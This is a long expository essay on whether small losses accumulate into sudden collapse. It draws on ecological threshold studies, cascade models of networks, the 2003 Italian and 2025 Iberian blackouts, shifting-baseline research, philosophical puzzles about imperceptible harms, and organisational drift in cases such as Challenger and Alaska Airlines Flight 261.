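The weak point is the tests' limited ability to detect thresholds. Hillebrand and colleagues ran the tests on simulated data that contained thresholds. The tests generally found them when the data had no random variation, but a moderate amount made the search for two clusters useless. A result of none in 36 is therefore roughly what one would expect whether thresholds are rare or common. It is evidence that thresholds are hard to find, but much weaker evidence that they don't exist.

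Critics also pointed out that pooling many systems can hide abrupt shifts in each one. Suppose a hundred lakes each turn murky abruptly, but their thresholds are spread evenly between 0.05 and 0.25 milligrams of phosphorus per litre. Each rise of 0.02 milligrams per litre tips another ten lakes, so the average clarity falls in a straight line although no single lake declines smoothly. The change is abrupt for a village that depends on one lake but gradual for a country that gets its fish from all hundred.

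Long records of single places avoid the pooling problem. *Measuring components of ecological resilience in long-term ecological datasets* introduces a set of studies, many based on sediments, that found several past ecosystem reorganisations in response to outside changes. But a reorganisation alone doesn't establish that an ecosystem has two stable states, since a steep but reversible response could leave a similar sediment record. Good long records are also scarce. According to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), this is partly why most research on ecosystem tipping points relies on models.

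In idw's *Are tipping points suitable concepts for developing environmental policies?* (2020), Hillebrand warns that people who wait for a clear tipping point may overlook small changes that add up. He accepts the boiling-frog model's claim about accumulation but doubts that anyone can use its claim about thresholds.

### Whether states grow fragile with age

Nothing like 4,601 controlled comparisons exists for human societies. *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), by Marten Scheffer, the ecologist who wrote about regime shifts with Carpenter, and his colleagues, takes an indirect approach. It applies survival analysis, which measures how the risk of death changes with age, to 324 premodern states spanning five millennia. If states don't become more fragile with age, a state that has lasted 200 years should be as likely to fall in the next decade as one founded last year.

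They found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply over about its first two centuries and then levelled off. In humans, the risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, so hardly anyone lives much beyond 100, whereas a few states lasted for millennia. The team interprets the rise as a loss of resilience and suggests environmental damage, growing inequality and institutions that enrich a few as possible causes. Kohler, an archaeologist on the team, argues in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that the shocks people usually blame are often just triggers whose effect depends on a society's internal dynamics.

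This fits the claim that resilience wears away, but the evidence is indirect because the study measured when states ended, not how well they coped with droughts or invasions at different ages. Historians may also know less about states that fell within a few years. If those states are missing from the data, young states will look safer than they were and the risk will seem to rise with age. Conversely, if fragile states fall early, the older ones are unusually sturdy, which would hide some of the ageing and might explain why the risk levels off.

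The study also can't distinguish an abrupt collapse from a smooth decline, because a list of end dates makes every ending look sudden, even that of a state that had been shrinking for a century. Today's societies differ from premodern states in many ways, but Scheffer argues in the University of Exeter's account of the study that we can't expect them to be immune to the same mechanisms.

### When to expect a threshold

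A threshold is most plausible when researchers can identify a strong reinforcing feedback, such as the one between plants and clear water in a shallow lake. The feedback has to outweigh the balancing feedbacks over some range of conditions. A weaker feedback makes a decline steeper but does not cause an abrupt shift.

Uniformity also affects how abrupt a shift is. In a lake of even depth, plants everywhere lose the light they need at about the same level of murkiness, whereas in a lake with shallow margins and a deep middle, they vanish from the middle first and the loss spreads gradually. Lake Veluwe's recovery was uneven in a somewhat similar way, with clear water over the stonewort beds while deeper parts were still murky. Differences between species or households can also make a decline more gradual, because the species or households don't all fail at once.

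How a system declines also depends on how tightly its parts are connected. When one herd grazes a whole pasture, or one fleet fishes a whole stock, a loss in one place can spread everywhere else. Losses mostly can't spread between reefs in different oceans, so each reef may collapse abruptly while the global total declines in small steps. Connections can also help, for example when larvae from healthy reefs settle on damaged ones, but that help stops if most reefs are damaged at the same time.

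Smooth decline is the better guess when a system's parts differ, the links between them are loose, and people ease the pressure as things get worse. It is also the better guess when nobody can say what the reinforcing feedback would be. Either way the guess should be tentative, because random variation easily hid the thresholds in Hillebrand's simulations.

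## Combined and cascading failures

A model with one pressure and one state variable is enough to describe a pasture, but a power grid, a hospital or a bank has many parts that wear out separately. A serious collapse usually requires several of them to fail, so the harm from a set of small losses depends on how they combine.

### From adding to multiplying

In the simplest case the losses add up, as the household's rent rises did.

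Losses can also fall on a reserve that several people rely on. Suppose ten hospital wards each have an emergency plan that relies on the same five spare nurses. Adding up the plans gives fifty nurses in reserve, but there are only five. Each plan works when tested alone, but may fail if two emergencies happen on the same night. If the hospital cuts the five nurses to three, all ten plans get weaker at once.

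Where safety depends on redundancy (several back-ups against the same accident), the effects of each back-up's deterioration multiply. Suppose a chemical tank has four barriers against overflowing, such as an automatic valve and an alarm, and each fails once in every 100 demands (occasions when the plant needs it). If the failures are independent, meaning one doesn't make another more likely, all four barriers fail together once in 100 × 100 × 100 × 100, or 100 million, demands. With 1,000 demands a year, the tank overflows about once in 100,000 years. If poor upkeep makes each barrier ten times as likely to fail, all four fail together once in 10,000 demands, and the tank overflows about once in ten years.

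Each barrier has become ten times as likely to fail, and an overflow has become 10,000 times as likely. The accident record would barely show the change, because the plant would probably still go five years without an overflow. A log of single-barrier failures would show it quickly, because these would be ten times as common.

This arithmetic is wrong if one event can disable all the barriers, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The event might be a flood, a power cut, a mistake that one maintenance crew repeats on every barrier, or a flaw in an AI model when the same model does all four checks. If such an event happens once in 1,000 demands, the tank overflows about once a year. That is ten times as often as with four badly worn but independent barriers, and 100,000 times as often as with four good ones.

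A common cause is also hard to find by testing the barriers one at a time. At this rate it accounts for only a tenth of each barrier's failures, so each barrier still fails about one time in 100, as before. Maintaining each barrier better, or adding a fifth that the same event can disable, barely helps. The barriers can also lose their independence gradually. A company may save money by giving two of them the same supplier, and later the other two, without changing how well each one performs.

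### Accidents that nobody could foresee

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them, because they combine two properties. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. Tight coupling means that one step follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that there is no time to step in. Either property is easier to manage without the other, since staff at a complex but loosely coupled university have time to work out what has gone wrong, and the ways a tightly coupled dam can fail are familiar enough to plan for. Perrow's main example of a system with both was the nuclear power station. He was sceptical about adding safety devices, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

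Perrow's normal accidents can happen without any earlier decline, since several trivial faults can coincide even in a plant in good condition. His theory therefore supports the idea that small failures combine, but not the idea that resilience wears away. Cutting an organisation's spare stock, staff or time links the two ideas, because it tightens the coupling between parts of the system. The theory is also hard to test, because Perrow rated industries for complexity and coupling largely by judgement, and almost any system looks complex after it has failed.

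Investigators often find the pattern he described. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed a series of power cuts around 2003 and reported that each began with a rather trivial event, such as a line touching a tree, which combined with other factors, such as equipment that was out of service.

### Damage that speeds itself up

Metal parts can break under a load that they have carried safely for years. Sobkowicz (2026), in *Below the Surface*, borrows the engineering theory of this process to describe the slow weakening of science as an institution. Let ω be the share of a beam's cross-section that no longer carries any load. The rest must carry everything, so the effective stress on it is

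σ / (1 − ω)

where σ is the stress on an undamaged beam. Damage in turn grows faster as the effective stress rises, at the rate C(σ/(1 − ω))^ν, where C and ν depend on the material. This is a reinforcing feedback.

If ν is 3, a beam that starts undamaged has lost 16% of its cross-section halfway through its life and 44% after nine tenths of it. It loses the other 56% in the last tenth, under the same constant load. On the folded curve of the worked equation, a pressure below the threshold is safe as long as nothing knocks the system out of its state, but in the damage equation every load eventually breaks the beam, and a lighter one only delays the collapse.

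The theory also covers combined damage. Suppose a structure has four kinds of damage, each of 20%. One alone would raise the effective stress by a quarter. For metals, engineers often assume that the damage adds up, here to 80%, so the remaining fifth carries five times the original stress. For brittle materials it may be better to multiply the surviving shares (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41), which gives an effective stress about 2.4 times the original. Sobkowicz also includes damage that proceeds without any load, like rust, and a term that lets one kind of damage speed up another.

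Sobkowicz proposes tracking four things in science: the capacity for discovery, the checking of results, public trust and the attractiveness of research as a career. He suggests that the growing number of papers can hide damage to all of them. He has not yet written equations for these quantities or fitted them to data, and he says that the evidence is too fragmentary to tell whether science is near a tipping point. He treats the analogy as a source of hypotheses. One weakness is that damage never heals in the equations behind the analogy, whereas a society can pay for more replication studies or win back trust. Sobkowicz turns to the ecologists' models for that reason. He also points out that science, unlike metal under fatigue, has opponents who can target its weakest part.

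### Three models of a cascade

When part of a beam fails, its load passes to the rest of the beam. In a network, a failure affects neighbouring parts first, so the outcome depends on where it starts and how the parts are linked. In a cascade, failures cause further failures. Three simple models describe different ways a cascade can spread.

In the sociologist Duncan Watts's *A Simple Model of Global Cascades on Random Networks* (2002), each member of a network adopts a new behaviour once a certain share of its neighbours has done so. If the share is one fifth, a member with five neighbours or fewer will follow a single adopter, but one with six needs two. A single adopter can therefore start a large cascade only if the members who would follow one adopter form a connected group across the network. In a large random network with this threshold, such a group exists when members have on average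 between one and about 5.8 neighbours. With fewer links the network is fragmented, and with more links most members have too many neighbours to follow a single adopter.

When the density of links is just below the upper limit for large cascades, most small shocks spread to few members, but a rare one reaches the connected web of easily swayed members and tips almost everybody. People who have seen the network survive many small shocks will reasonably think it stable, and the shock that brings it down may look like all the others. A dense network can also drift into this range if it gradually loses links or its members become slightly easier to sway.

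Failures can also spread through overload. *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (Motter and Lai, 2002) models a network in which every pair of nodes (the points of a network, such as power stations) exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path between them. A node's load is the number of shortest paths that run through it, and its capacity is its original load plus a margin α. Removing one node moves its traffic to other paths. Any node whose load now exceeds its capacity fails, and the traffic moves again. This repeats until no node is overloaded.

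In simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes, a few of which had very many links, removing the single most loaded node cut off more than 3,000 others when each node could carry 20% more than its normal load. Removing a random node usually did very little. In networks where every node had three links, neither kind of removal caused a cascade, even with a margin of 5%. In a simulation using a map of the western United States power grid, the loss of one highly loaded node more than halved the connected part of the grid, even when every node could carry twice its normal load.

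The margin α is one measure of resilience, and it shrinks as traffic grows while capacity stays the same. Nothing fails while this happens, and the network still survives most random faults.

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, published in *Nature* in 2010, modelled two networks that depend on each other. A 2010 lecture version with the same title gives the example of power stations that depend on computer servers for control, while the servers depend on the stations for electricity. Each node in network A depends on one node in network B, and vice versa. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network. When some nodes in A fail at random, their partners in B fail too. The failures in A also cut off a few of its surviving nodes from the main body, so those nodes and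 their partners fail. This cuts off more nodes in B, whose partners in A then fail, and the cascade continues until no more nodes are cut off or none are left.

A random network with an average of k links per node breaks up when the surviving share of its nodes drops to 1/k. An interdependent pair of such networks breaks up sooner, when the share drops to about 2.4554/k. With four links per node, the single network breaks up after losing 75% of its nodes and the pair after losing 38.6%.

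As a single network loses nodes, its main body shrinks smoothly to nothing, whereas the pair still has a working core of about 31% of its nodes at the threshold and loses all of it beyond that point. The following results come from solving the model's equations on either side of the threshold.

| Share of nodes that fail at first | Main body of a single network | Working core of the pair |
|---|---|---|
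| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |

The collapse at 39% is slow, however. After the first failures 61% of the nodes remain, and the next three rounds reduce this to 54%, 45% and 41%. The losses then get smaller, leaving about 33% working after ten rounds and about 29% after twenty. Someone watching only these rounds might well think the cascade was dying out. The core then falls from about 25% after round 25 to nothing by round 31. The closer the initial loss is to the threshold, the longer the cascade takes to finish.

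Buldyrev and colleagues also found that highly connected hubs, which make a single network more robust against random failures, make a pair of interdependent networks more fragile, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other. These results assume that every node needs its partner and that there are no back-ups or repairs. Some of the same researchers later found that the collapse becomes gradual again if enough nodes can work without a partner, as a hospital with a diesel generator can during a power cut.

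### Italy, 28 September 2003

Power grids are the standard example for all these models. On the night of 28 September 2003, Italy was importing about a quarter of its electricity, mostly over the Alps. According to the *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004) by UCTE, the association of continental Europe's grid operators, the trouble began at 03:01 on a Swiss line running at 86% of its capacity. Current heats a line and makes it sag, and this one sagged close enough to a tree for the current to jump across, which shut the line down. Operators couldn't switch it back on because the heavy flow on the other lines had pushed the voltages at its two ends too far out of phase.

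The current moved to a neighbouring line, which now ran at about 110% of its rated load. It could carry that load for only about 15 minutes, but the operators did not know that. At 03:11 the Swiss control centre asked its Italian counterpart to reduce imports by 300 MW. Italy had done so by 03:21, but this was not enough. At 03:25 the second line sagged into a tree, and 12 seconds later the remaining links had shut down, cutting Italy off from the rest of the European grid.

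The country was now short of about 6,600 MW. Automatic systems disconnected about 10,900 MW of demand, far more than the missing imports, but power stations were disconnecting to protect their equipment, which removed another 7,500 MW of supply. The grid frequency fell from 50 to 47.5 hertz, a level at which the remaining stations disconnect, and two and a half minutes after the separation nearly the whole system had shut down. The last customers got their power back after about 18 hours.

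The slow pressure in this case was trade. Engineers had built the links between countries so that national grids could help one another in emergencies. UCTE states that growing cross-border trade, which the original design had not allowed for, led operators to run the system "closer and closer to its limits". Yet just before the first failure the system still complied with the N-1 rule, which requires that the loss of any single element should not endanger the whole. Because a system either passes or fails this rule, operators cannot tell from compliance alone that the margin is narrowing.

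The collapse was not inevitable at that level of trade. Italy's pumped-storage plants, which use electricity at night to move water uphill, were drawing about 3,500 MW, more than ten times the reduction the Swiss centre asked for. Shutting them down was the recognised remedy, but no formal procedure required it. The same two Swiss lines had failed together in September 2000. UCTE blamed human, technical and organisational factors after the first failure, and found no fundamental deficiencies in its own rules.

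The Swiss energy office, SFOE, disagreed with UCTE's interim report. It said the reasons given there were merely the trigger of the blackout, not its cause, and pressed for binding rules on electricity trading. SFOE and UCTE could accept the same sequence of events and still disagree about what to fix. The Italian and French regulators could not agree with SFOE on a joint inquiry. According to their own report, AEEG and CRE (2004), SFOE wanted the grid companies to take part, which the other two thought would compromise the inquiry's independence. All of these bodies had some interest in the outcome, including UCTE, although its expert group came from countries that were not involved.

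Europe has had overload cascades since then. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes one in which a broken wire shut down a major line, part of the grid then unexpectedly lost generation, and the remaining lines became overloaded.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout was Europe's most severe in over twenty years. The voltage was too high, but the lines were not overloaded as they were in Italy. In *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), ENTSO-E, the European grid operators' association, calls it the first of its kind.

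Long high-voltage lines raise the voltage when they carry little power. Grid operators hold it down with equipment that absorbs reactive power, mainly generators and large coils called shunt reactors. A generator that disconnects usually stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises. Other generators may then disconnect to protect themselves, which raises the voltage further in a reinforcing feedback.

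ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) sets out the weaknesses that allowed it to run away:

- Spain allowed up to 435 kV on its 400 kV network, where Portugal's limit was 420 kV. This left little room below the voltage at which generators disconnect.
- Renewable plants kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so they did not respond to the voltage.
- Some conventional power stations absorbed less than the rules asked of them, and paid no penalty for it.
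- Staff had to switch the shunt reactors by hand. At 12:32 only about 58% of their capacity was connected.
- Many generators had protective settings that did not match the requirements or the needs of the grid.

The power engineer Bialek (2026) adds that only ten conventional plants were providing dynamic voltage support, and few of them were in the south, where the trouble started. He also points out that the voltage rise was not unexpected.

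One factor was the operators' response to an earlier problem. Power had been oscillating across the European grid that day, and the French and Spanish operators followed their agreed procedure to damp the oscillations. This worked, but it also reduced the load on the lines and raised the voltage. Staff had also disconnected some of the shunt reactors, which lower voltage, because the voltage had dropped at times during the oscillations. This fits what Perrow called interactive complexity, since actions that were each sensible together used up the margin.

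At 12:32:57, plants around Granada producing 355 MW disconnected. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* gives the voltage on the 400 kV network then as 417.9 kV, well inside Spain's limit. Another 727 MW disconnected at 12:33:16, and 928 MW a second later. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first disconnection, the peninsula had separated from France and Morocco, and Spain and Portugal lost power completely. The panel described the day as a typical spring day, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *ENTSO-E publishes final report on 2025 Spain, Portugal blackout* (2026).

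The grid incident in Spain and Portugal is strong evidence that weaknesses combine. High voltage was also a common cause, since it acted on many generators that planners might have treated as separate. The incident is weaker evidence for gradual decline, because the panel listed faults that were present together but did not trace one margin shrinking over the years. Missing data also prevented the panel from identifying why some generators disconnected, according to WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026).

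### The power engineers' objection

Power engineers object that simple network models misrepresent how a grid works. Electricity spreads over every available path between two points instead of taking only the shortest, and more of it flows where the impedance, or opposition to the current, is lower. For example, UCTE notes that extra generation in France to supply Italy changes the flows on all four of Italy's Alpine borders. An overloaded line also takes time to fail, whereas an overloaded node in Motter and Lai's model fails at once. The second Swiss line lasted 24 minutes, and better-informed operators could have saved it in that time.

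Besides overload, UCTE lists four ways a grid can fail: generators falling out of step, growing oscillations, a frequency outside the permitted range, and voltage collapse. Motter and Lai's model covers only about the first 24 minutes of the Italian blackout, before power stations shut down. If those stations had kept running, the cuts in demand would have been more than enough.

The interdependence model also fits Italy's 2003 blackout poorly, although the blackout is its best-known example. In the *Nature* version of their paper, Buldyrev and colleagues used maps of Italy's power grid and internet network and presented the blackout as a case of two networks bringing each other down. UCTE explained the collapse without such a loop. It mainly cited the line that could not be reconnected, the weak response to the overload, and the instability inside Italy, and it also raised a question about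 tree cutting. The model's mathematics is still correct and may fit other pairs of systems.

Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack tested the objection in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (2010). They simulated failures and attacks on 40 areas of the eastern US grid, and compared measures based only on the pattern of links with blackout sizes from a model that included the physics of power flow. Both approaches showed that deliberate attacks do more damage than random failures, but their results for individual events were only mildly correlated, and they differed on which kinds of attack were worst. The simple models are therefore reasonable evidence that concentrated load makes a network fragile, but a poor guide to which part of a real grid to protect.

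Iberia also shows that the right remedy depends on the mechanism of failure. Motter, in *Cascade control and defense in complex networks*, found that deliberately removing some elements immediately after the first failure makes an overload cascade much smaller. In Italy, this would have meant shutting down the pumps at 03:11, which would probably have worked. In Spain and Portugal, automatic systems did disconnect customers, but cutting demand reduces the power flowing through the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further. ENTSO-E concluded that these defences could not have stopped a collapse caused by high voltage.

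## Why each small worsening is accepted

The boiling-frog model depends on people accepting each small worsening. They might not notice it, or they might notice it and correctly judge that one more step is worth taking. Each person might contribute too little to feel responsible for the total. An organisation might also come to treat its own warning signs as routine. The evidence for each explanation is different, and a cure for one can leave the others untouched, though people often treat them all as one failing, usually complacency.

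### Baselines that move

In a 1995 essay, the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the stocks it finds at the start of its career as the natural state and measures later losses from there. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and treats those as natural. Pauly called this the *shifting baseline syndrome*. Even if every scientist measures accurately, the total loss goes unnoticed because no single career covers it.

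Pauly relied on anecdotes, but fishers' memories fit his idea. Old fishers in the Gulf of California reported catching up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers did on theirs, and few of the young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common. Memories of best days are weak evidence, because old fishers have more days to choose from and people exaggerate over time, but a 25-fold difference is hard to explain by these biases alone.

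Baselines can also move within one lifetime. Jared Diamond, an American geographer, suggested that creeping normality explains how the people of Easter Island could cut down their last trees, because the forest shrank over decades and no year looked very different from the one before. The example is weak evidence, since nobody recorded what the islanders thought and other researchers blame much of the deforestation on rats that ate the palm seeds. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues (2024) analysed the genomes of past islanders and found no sign of the population collapse that Diamond described.

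*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) measured how quickly people's idea of normal temperatures changes. The researchers collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts by 12.8 million people in the continental United States, written between March 2014 and November 2016. They used a list of words to identify posts about weather and counted them by county and week. Because some places and seasons had warmed or cooled more than others since the 1980s, they could test whether people comment less on an unusual temperature after several years of it.

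In the coldest quarter of the data, people posted more about the weather when a week was colder than the county's 1981 to 1990 average, but the extra posts disappeared after about five years of such cold. Humid heat became unremarkable even faster, though that estimate is less precise. The pattern suggests that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years ago, with the more recent of those years counting most.

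When people compare the weather with that of only a few years earlier, they miss the total change. Suppose a place warms by 0.05 °C a year and people compare each year with the one four years before. They will always perceive 0.2 °C of warming, even after eighty years, when the total has reached 4 °C, because their perception depends only on the rate of warming. Moore and colleagues did a fuller calculation with climate projections for a high-emissions future and found that 26% of years this century would still be cooler than Americans would expect.

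The team also scored the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Mood stayed worse in unusually cold weeks and in unusually hot, humid ones, even after five to ten years of them. People had stopped remarking on the temperature but had not adapted to it, because it still bothered them. They may also have kept noticing it, since people can notice the weather without posting about it. Moore and colleagues expect storms, floods and wildfires to be harder to get used to than ordinary temperatures.

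A gradual trend that fails to alarm people as a curve might alarm them if it were presented differently. Liu, Snell and colleagues tested this in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, using a fictional town known for its cold winters and lake skating. They recruited 799 Americans online and analysed the answers of 766. About half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the rest saw a graph marking whether the lake had frozen in each of those years. The researchers built the graphs in pairs, so that each lake graph had as strong a trend as its matching temperature graph.

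On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the lake data rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 on average, compared with 6.6 for people who saw the temperatures. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, although they had seen no temperature data. The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), reports an effect of 0.40 standard deviations (uncertainty range 0.26 to 0.54), which psychologists usually call small to moderate.

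Part of the explanation is that people see sudden shifts in the lake data that aren't there. In a second experiment with 392 people, 73% of those who saw lake data reported a sudden shift, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures, although the researchers had generated both datasets with a constant rate of change. A statistical model designed to find sudden shifts also tended to find them in the lake data. A gradual trend in temperature is hard to see among the ups and downs of individual years, but a run of frozen winters followed by mostly ice-free ones looks like a break. A third experiment used real records from five lakes and found a similar gap, 7.8 against 6.7, though the researchers had picked the lakes with the clearest trends.

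These results are more modest than the fable suggests. Participants rated the temperature curve 6.6 out of 10, so they were not indifferent to it. They also saw eighty years of data in one sitting, whereas people live through a change one year at a time, and the experiments did not test whether the lake graph made anyone act. If the lake graph alarms people by making them see a threshold that isn't there, it will mislead anyone trying to find out whether a real system has one.

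### A ruinous series of sensible steps

Someone who perceives everything correctly can still choose a ruinous series of steps. The philosopher Warren Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a man who agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. At the start of each week he can try out any settings he likes. The dial then returns to its previous position, and he can either leave it there or move it up by one. Each move up earns him $10,000, and he can never move the dial down. The puzzle has five steps:

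1. He cannot feel the difference between any setting and the next.
2. He cares only about money and pain. He wants more of the one and less of the other.
3. At every setting he therefore prefers to go up by one, because he gets $10,000 and feels no worse.
4. He can easily feel the difference between settings that are far apart. At 1,000 he is in so much lasting pain that he would give back all $10 million to return to 0.
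5. If he does what he prefers each week, he reaches 1,000.

He ends up much worse off by his own standards than when he began, though no single choice looks like a mistake. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. Standard theories of rational choice rule out such circular preferences, yet most people would probably share them.

Some philosophers deny that neighbouring settings feel the same. Arntzenius and McCarthy suggest that the man describe the pain at each setting many times over. He might call one setting moderately painful 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time. This tiny difference is evidence that the higher setting hurts more. He should then expect each step to add some pain, and at some point the money will no longer make up for it.

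In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the puzzle remains even if the self-torturer can feel each step slightly, since a large sum of money is still worth a very slight pain. They also consider a smoker for whom each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of starting a cancer. The trade-off is the same every time, so the smoker has no more reason to refuse one cigarette than another. If the chance were one in 10,000, the risk from a single cigarette would be negligible, but someone who smoked 10,000 would have a 63% chance of cancer.

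Quinn's own solution was for the man to plan at the start to stop at a reasonable point, say 300, and to stop there even though 301 will look better when he arrives. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects that this explains too little, because a man who never makes a plan, takes the money every week and ends up in agony has not broken any plan but has plainly gone wrong somewhere.

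White proposes instead that the man should act as if he had planned all along. He may take a step only if it could have belonged to a plan that was reasonable at the outset. In practice, he should compare each setting with all the earlier ones, not only the one just before it. For example, he might look at every fiftieth setting and find that he prefers 300, with its $3 million, to every lower setting on the list, but that 350 is worse than one of them. He should then stop at 300.

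This rule applies only to someone who could have foreseen the series. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a self-torturer with amnesia, who forgets each offer and has no reason to expect another. They judge that he acts reasonably, even though he ends up in the same pain. In real declines, people often learn only after many steps that a choice was one of a series.

Quinn's case supports the claim that people accept each step, but it has no threshold, since the pain rises smoothly. In a system with a threshold, a step often does more harm than it seems to. A farmer who adds an animal to Noy-Meir's pasture gets more meat immediately but makes the pasture less resilient. If he counted that loss, he would turn down some of the steps that now look worthwhile. People who seem to be in the self-torturer's position may just be leaving something out, and for them better measurement would be enough to correct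 the mistake.

### Shares too small to matter

White's rule applies only when one person faces the whole series of steps, but in many declines different people take different steps. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the standard example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each have one victim, and each turns up the current on that victim a thousand times, in steps too small to feel. By the end every victim is in severe pain, and each torturer has clearly done something terrible to somebody. In a second version, quoted in the New Statesman, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand instruments. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer has made any victim's pain perceptibly worse.

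According to Shrader-Frechette (1987), Parfit answers that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause perceptible harm. Shrader-Frechette argues that probabilistic risk assessment deals better with imperceptible harms. Risk assessors typically multiply a small risk by the number of people who bear it. If a factory raises the risk of a fatal cancer by one in a million for each of 10 million people, none of them can detect the change, but about ten of them will die.

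If there is a threshold, equal contributions can have unequal effects. Suppose 100 farmers share the pasture from the earlier grazing model, and their herds add up to 0.3. If one more farmer brings a herd of the same size as the others, the total reaches 0.303 and the animals eat the pasture bare. A farmer who doesn't know where the threshold lies should treat his own herd as having a small chance of causing the whole loss. The philosopher Shelly Kagan made this kind of argument in 2011 about people who buy factory-farmed chicken. Critics reply that supply chains have slack, so the chance that one purchase changes anything may be much lower than a simple average suggests.

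There is some direct evidence that people behave worse when they share responsibility. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, had participants choose between receiving money and saving the life of a mouse. Some decided alone about one mouse, while others decided in groups of eight, where all eight mice died if anyone took the money. Significantly more people took the money in groups, mainly because they thought their own choice was less likely to matter. The experiment is an extreme case because one person could cause all the harm, whereas a slow decline usually takes many people.

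Self-interest adds to the problem. Each boat off Newfoundland kept its whole catch but shared the loss of cod with every other boat. A skipper could understand this and still have no reason to be the only one to stop fishing.

### Organisations that drift

Organisations have all of these problems and one of their own, because they write down what counts as acceptable and can rewrite it.

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and its seven crew members died. Rubber rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets had failed in the cold. Engineers had known since the second shuttle flight, in 1981, that hot gas could erode these rings. The design allowed for no erosion, but the shuttle had returned safely, and tests suggested that a ring could lose much more material before it failed. The engineers therefore classed the damage as an acceptable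 risk, and they judged the greater damage on later flights by what they had already accepted.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the records for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this the *normalization of deviance*. She argued that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, and that the official reviews had approved each new level of damage as normal. Many people had believed that managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to the schedule. The warnings were also less clear at the time than they later seemed, since flights with damaged rings alternated with flights with undamaged ones. On the eve of the launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer advised against flying with the rings colder than 53 °F (12 °C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. They couldn't prove that cold was the problem, and their managers overruled them.

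Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, criticised the reasoning behind the approvals. On one flight, the erosion had reached a third of the depth at which a ring failed in a test, and NASA officials called this a safety factor of three. But the rings were not supposed to erode at all. The erosion was a sign that nobody fully understood the joint, so nobody could predict how deep it would be on the next flight.

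*Challenger* fits the boiling-frog model only in part. Technicians fitted new rings for each flight, so the hardware wasn't gradually wearing out. But the gap between the damage NASA tolerated and the damage that would destroy the shuttle did shrink. In 2003 the agency lost *Columbia* and another seven people after insulating foam broke off during launch and hit the wing. Foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 flights for which pictures existed, and managers had come to treat the damage mainly as a repair job.

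In 1997 the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered a general explanation, picturing an organisation's daily work as a point that moves around inside three boundaries. If it crosses the first, the organisation goes bankrupt. If it crosses the second, staff have more work than they can manage, and if it crosses the third, there are accidents. Managers push the work away from bankruptcy by demanding efficiency, and staff push it away from overload by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both pushes tend to move the work towards the accident boundary unless something pushes back. People feel the limits of money and workload every week, but they may not know where the accident boundary is until they have crossed it.

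Back-up defences make that boundary harder to see. Rasmussen pointed out that breaching one of several defences usually has no visible effect, and that whether one worker's shortcut is safe depends on the shortcuts others are taking. One of his examples was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. People in different places had made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable, each for local reasons and without seeing how the decisions would interact.

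Sidney Dekker developed these ideas in *Drift into Failure* (2011). His main case is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed in January 2000, killing all 88 people on board, after the threads wore away in a screw mechanism that moved part of the tail. In the 1960s the manufacturer recommended greasing the mechanism every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval grew in several steps, and by 1996 the airline was greasing it about every 2,550 hours. Each extension looked reasonable next to the previous interval, and the aircraft kept flying. Dekker stressed that regulators and other bodies meant to prevent drift can become part of it, because they too judge each step against the last.

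This case fits the model better than *Challenger* does, because the mechanism was wearing out. The longer interval also made an ordinary mistake more dangerous. Under the new schedule, one botched greasing left the threads poorly protected for about 2,550 hours, when it would have been about 350 under the original recommendation.

However, drift is much easier to see in hindsight. Someone who works backwards from a crash will usually find a series of relaxed standards. But airlines often lengthen maintenance intervals, sometimes because their records show that the shorter ones achieved nothing, and few of these decisions lead to a crash. To know how dangerous drift is, researchers would also have to count the organisations that relaxed their standards without harm, but case studies of disasters leave these out. Rasmussen's model is also hard to test, because almost any accident will fit it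 if the accident boundary can only be located afterwards.

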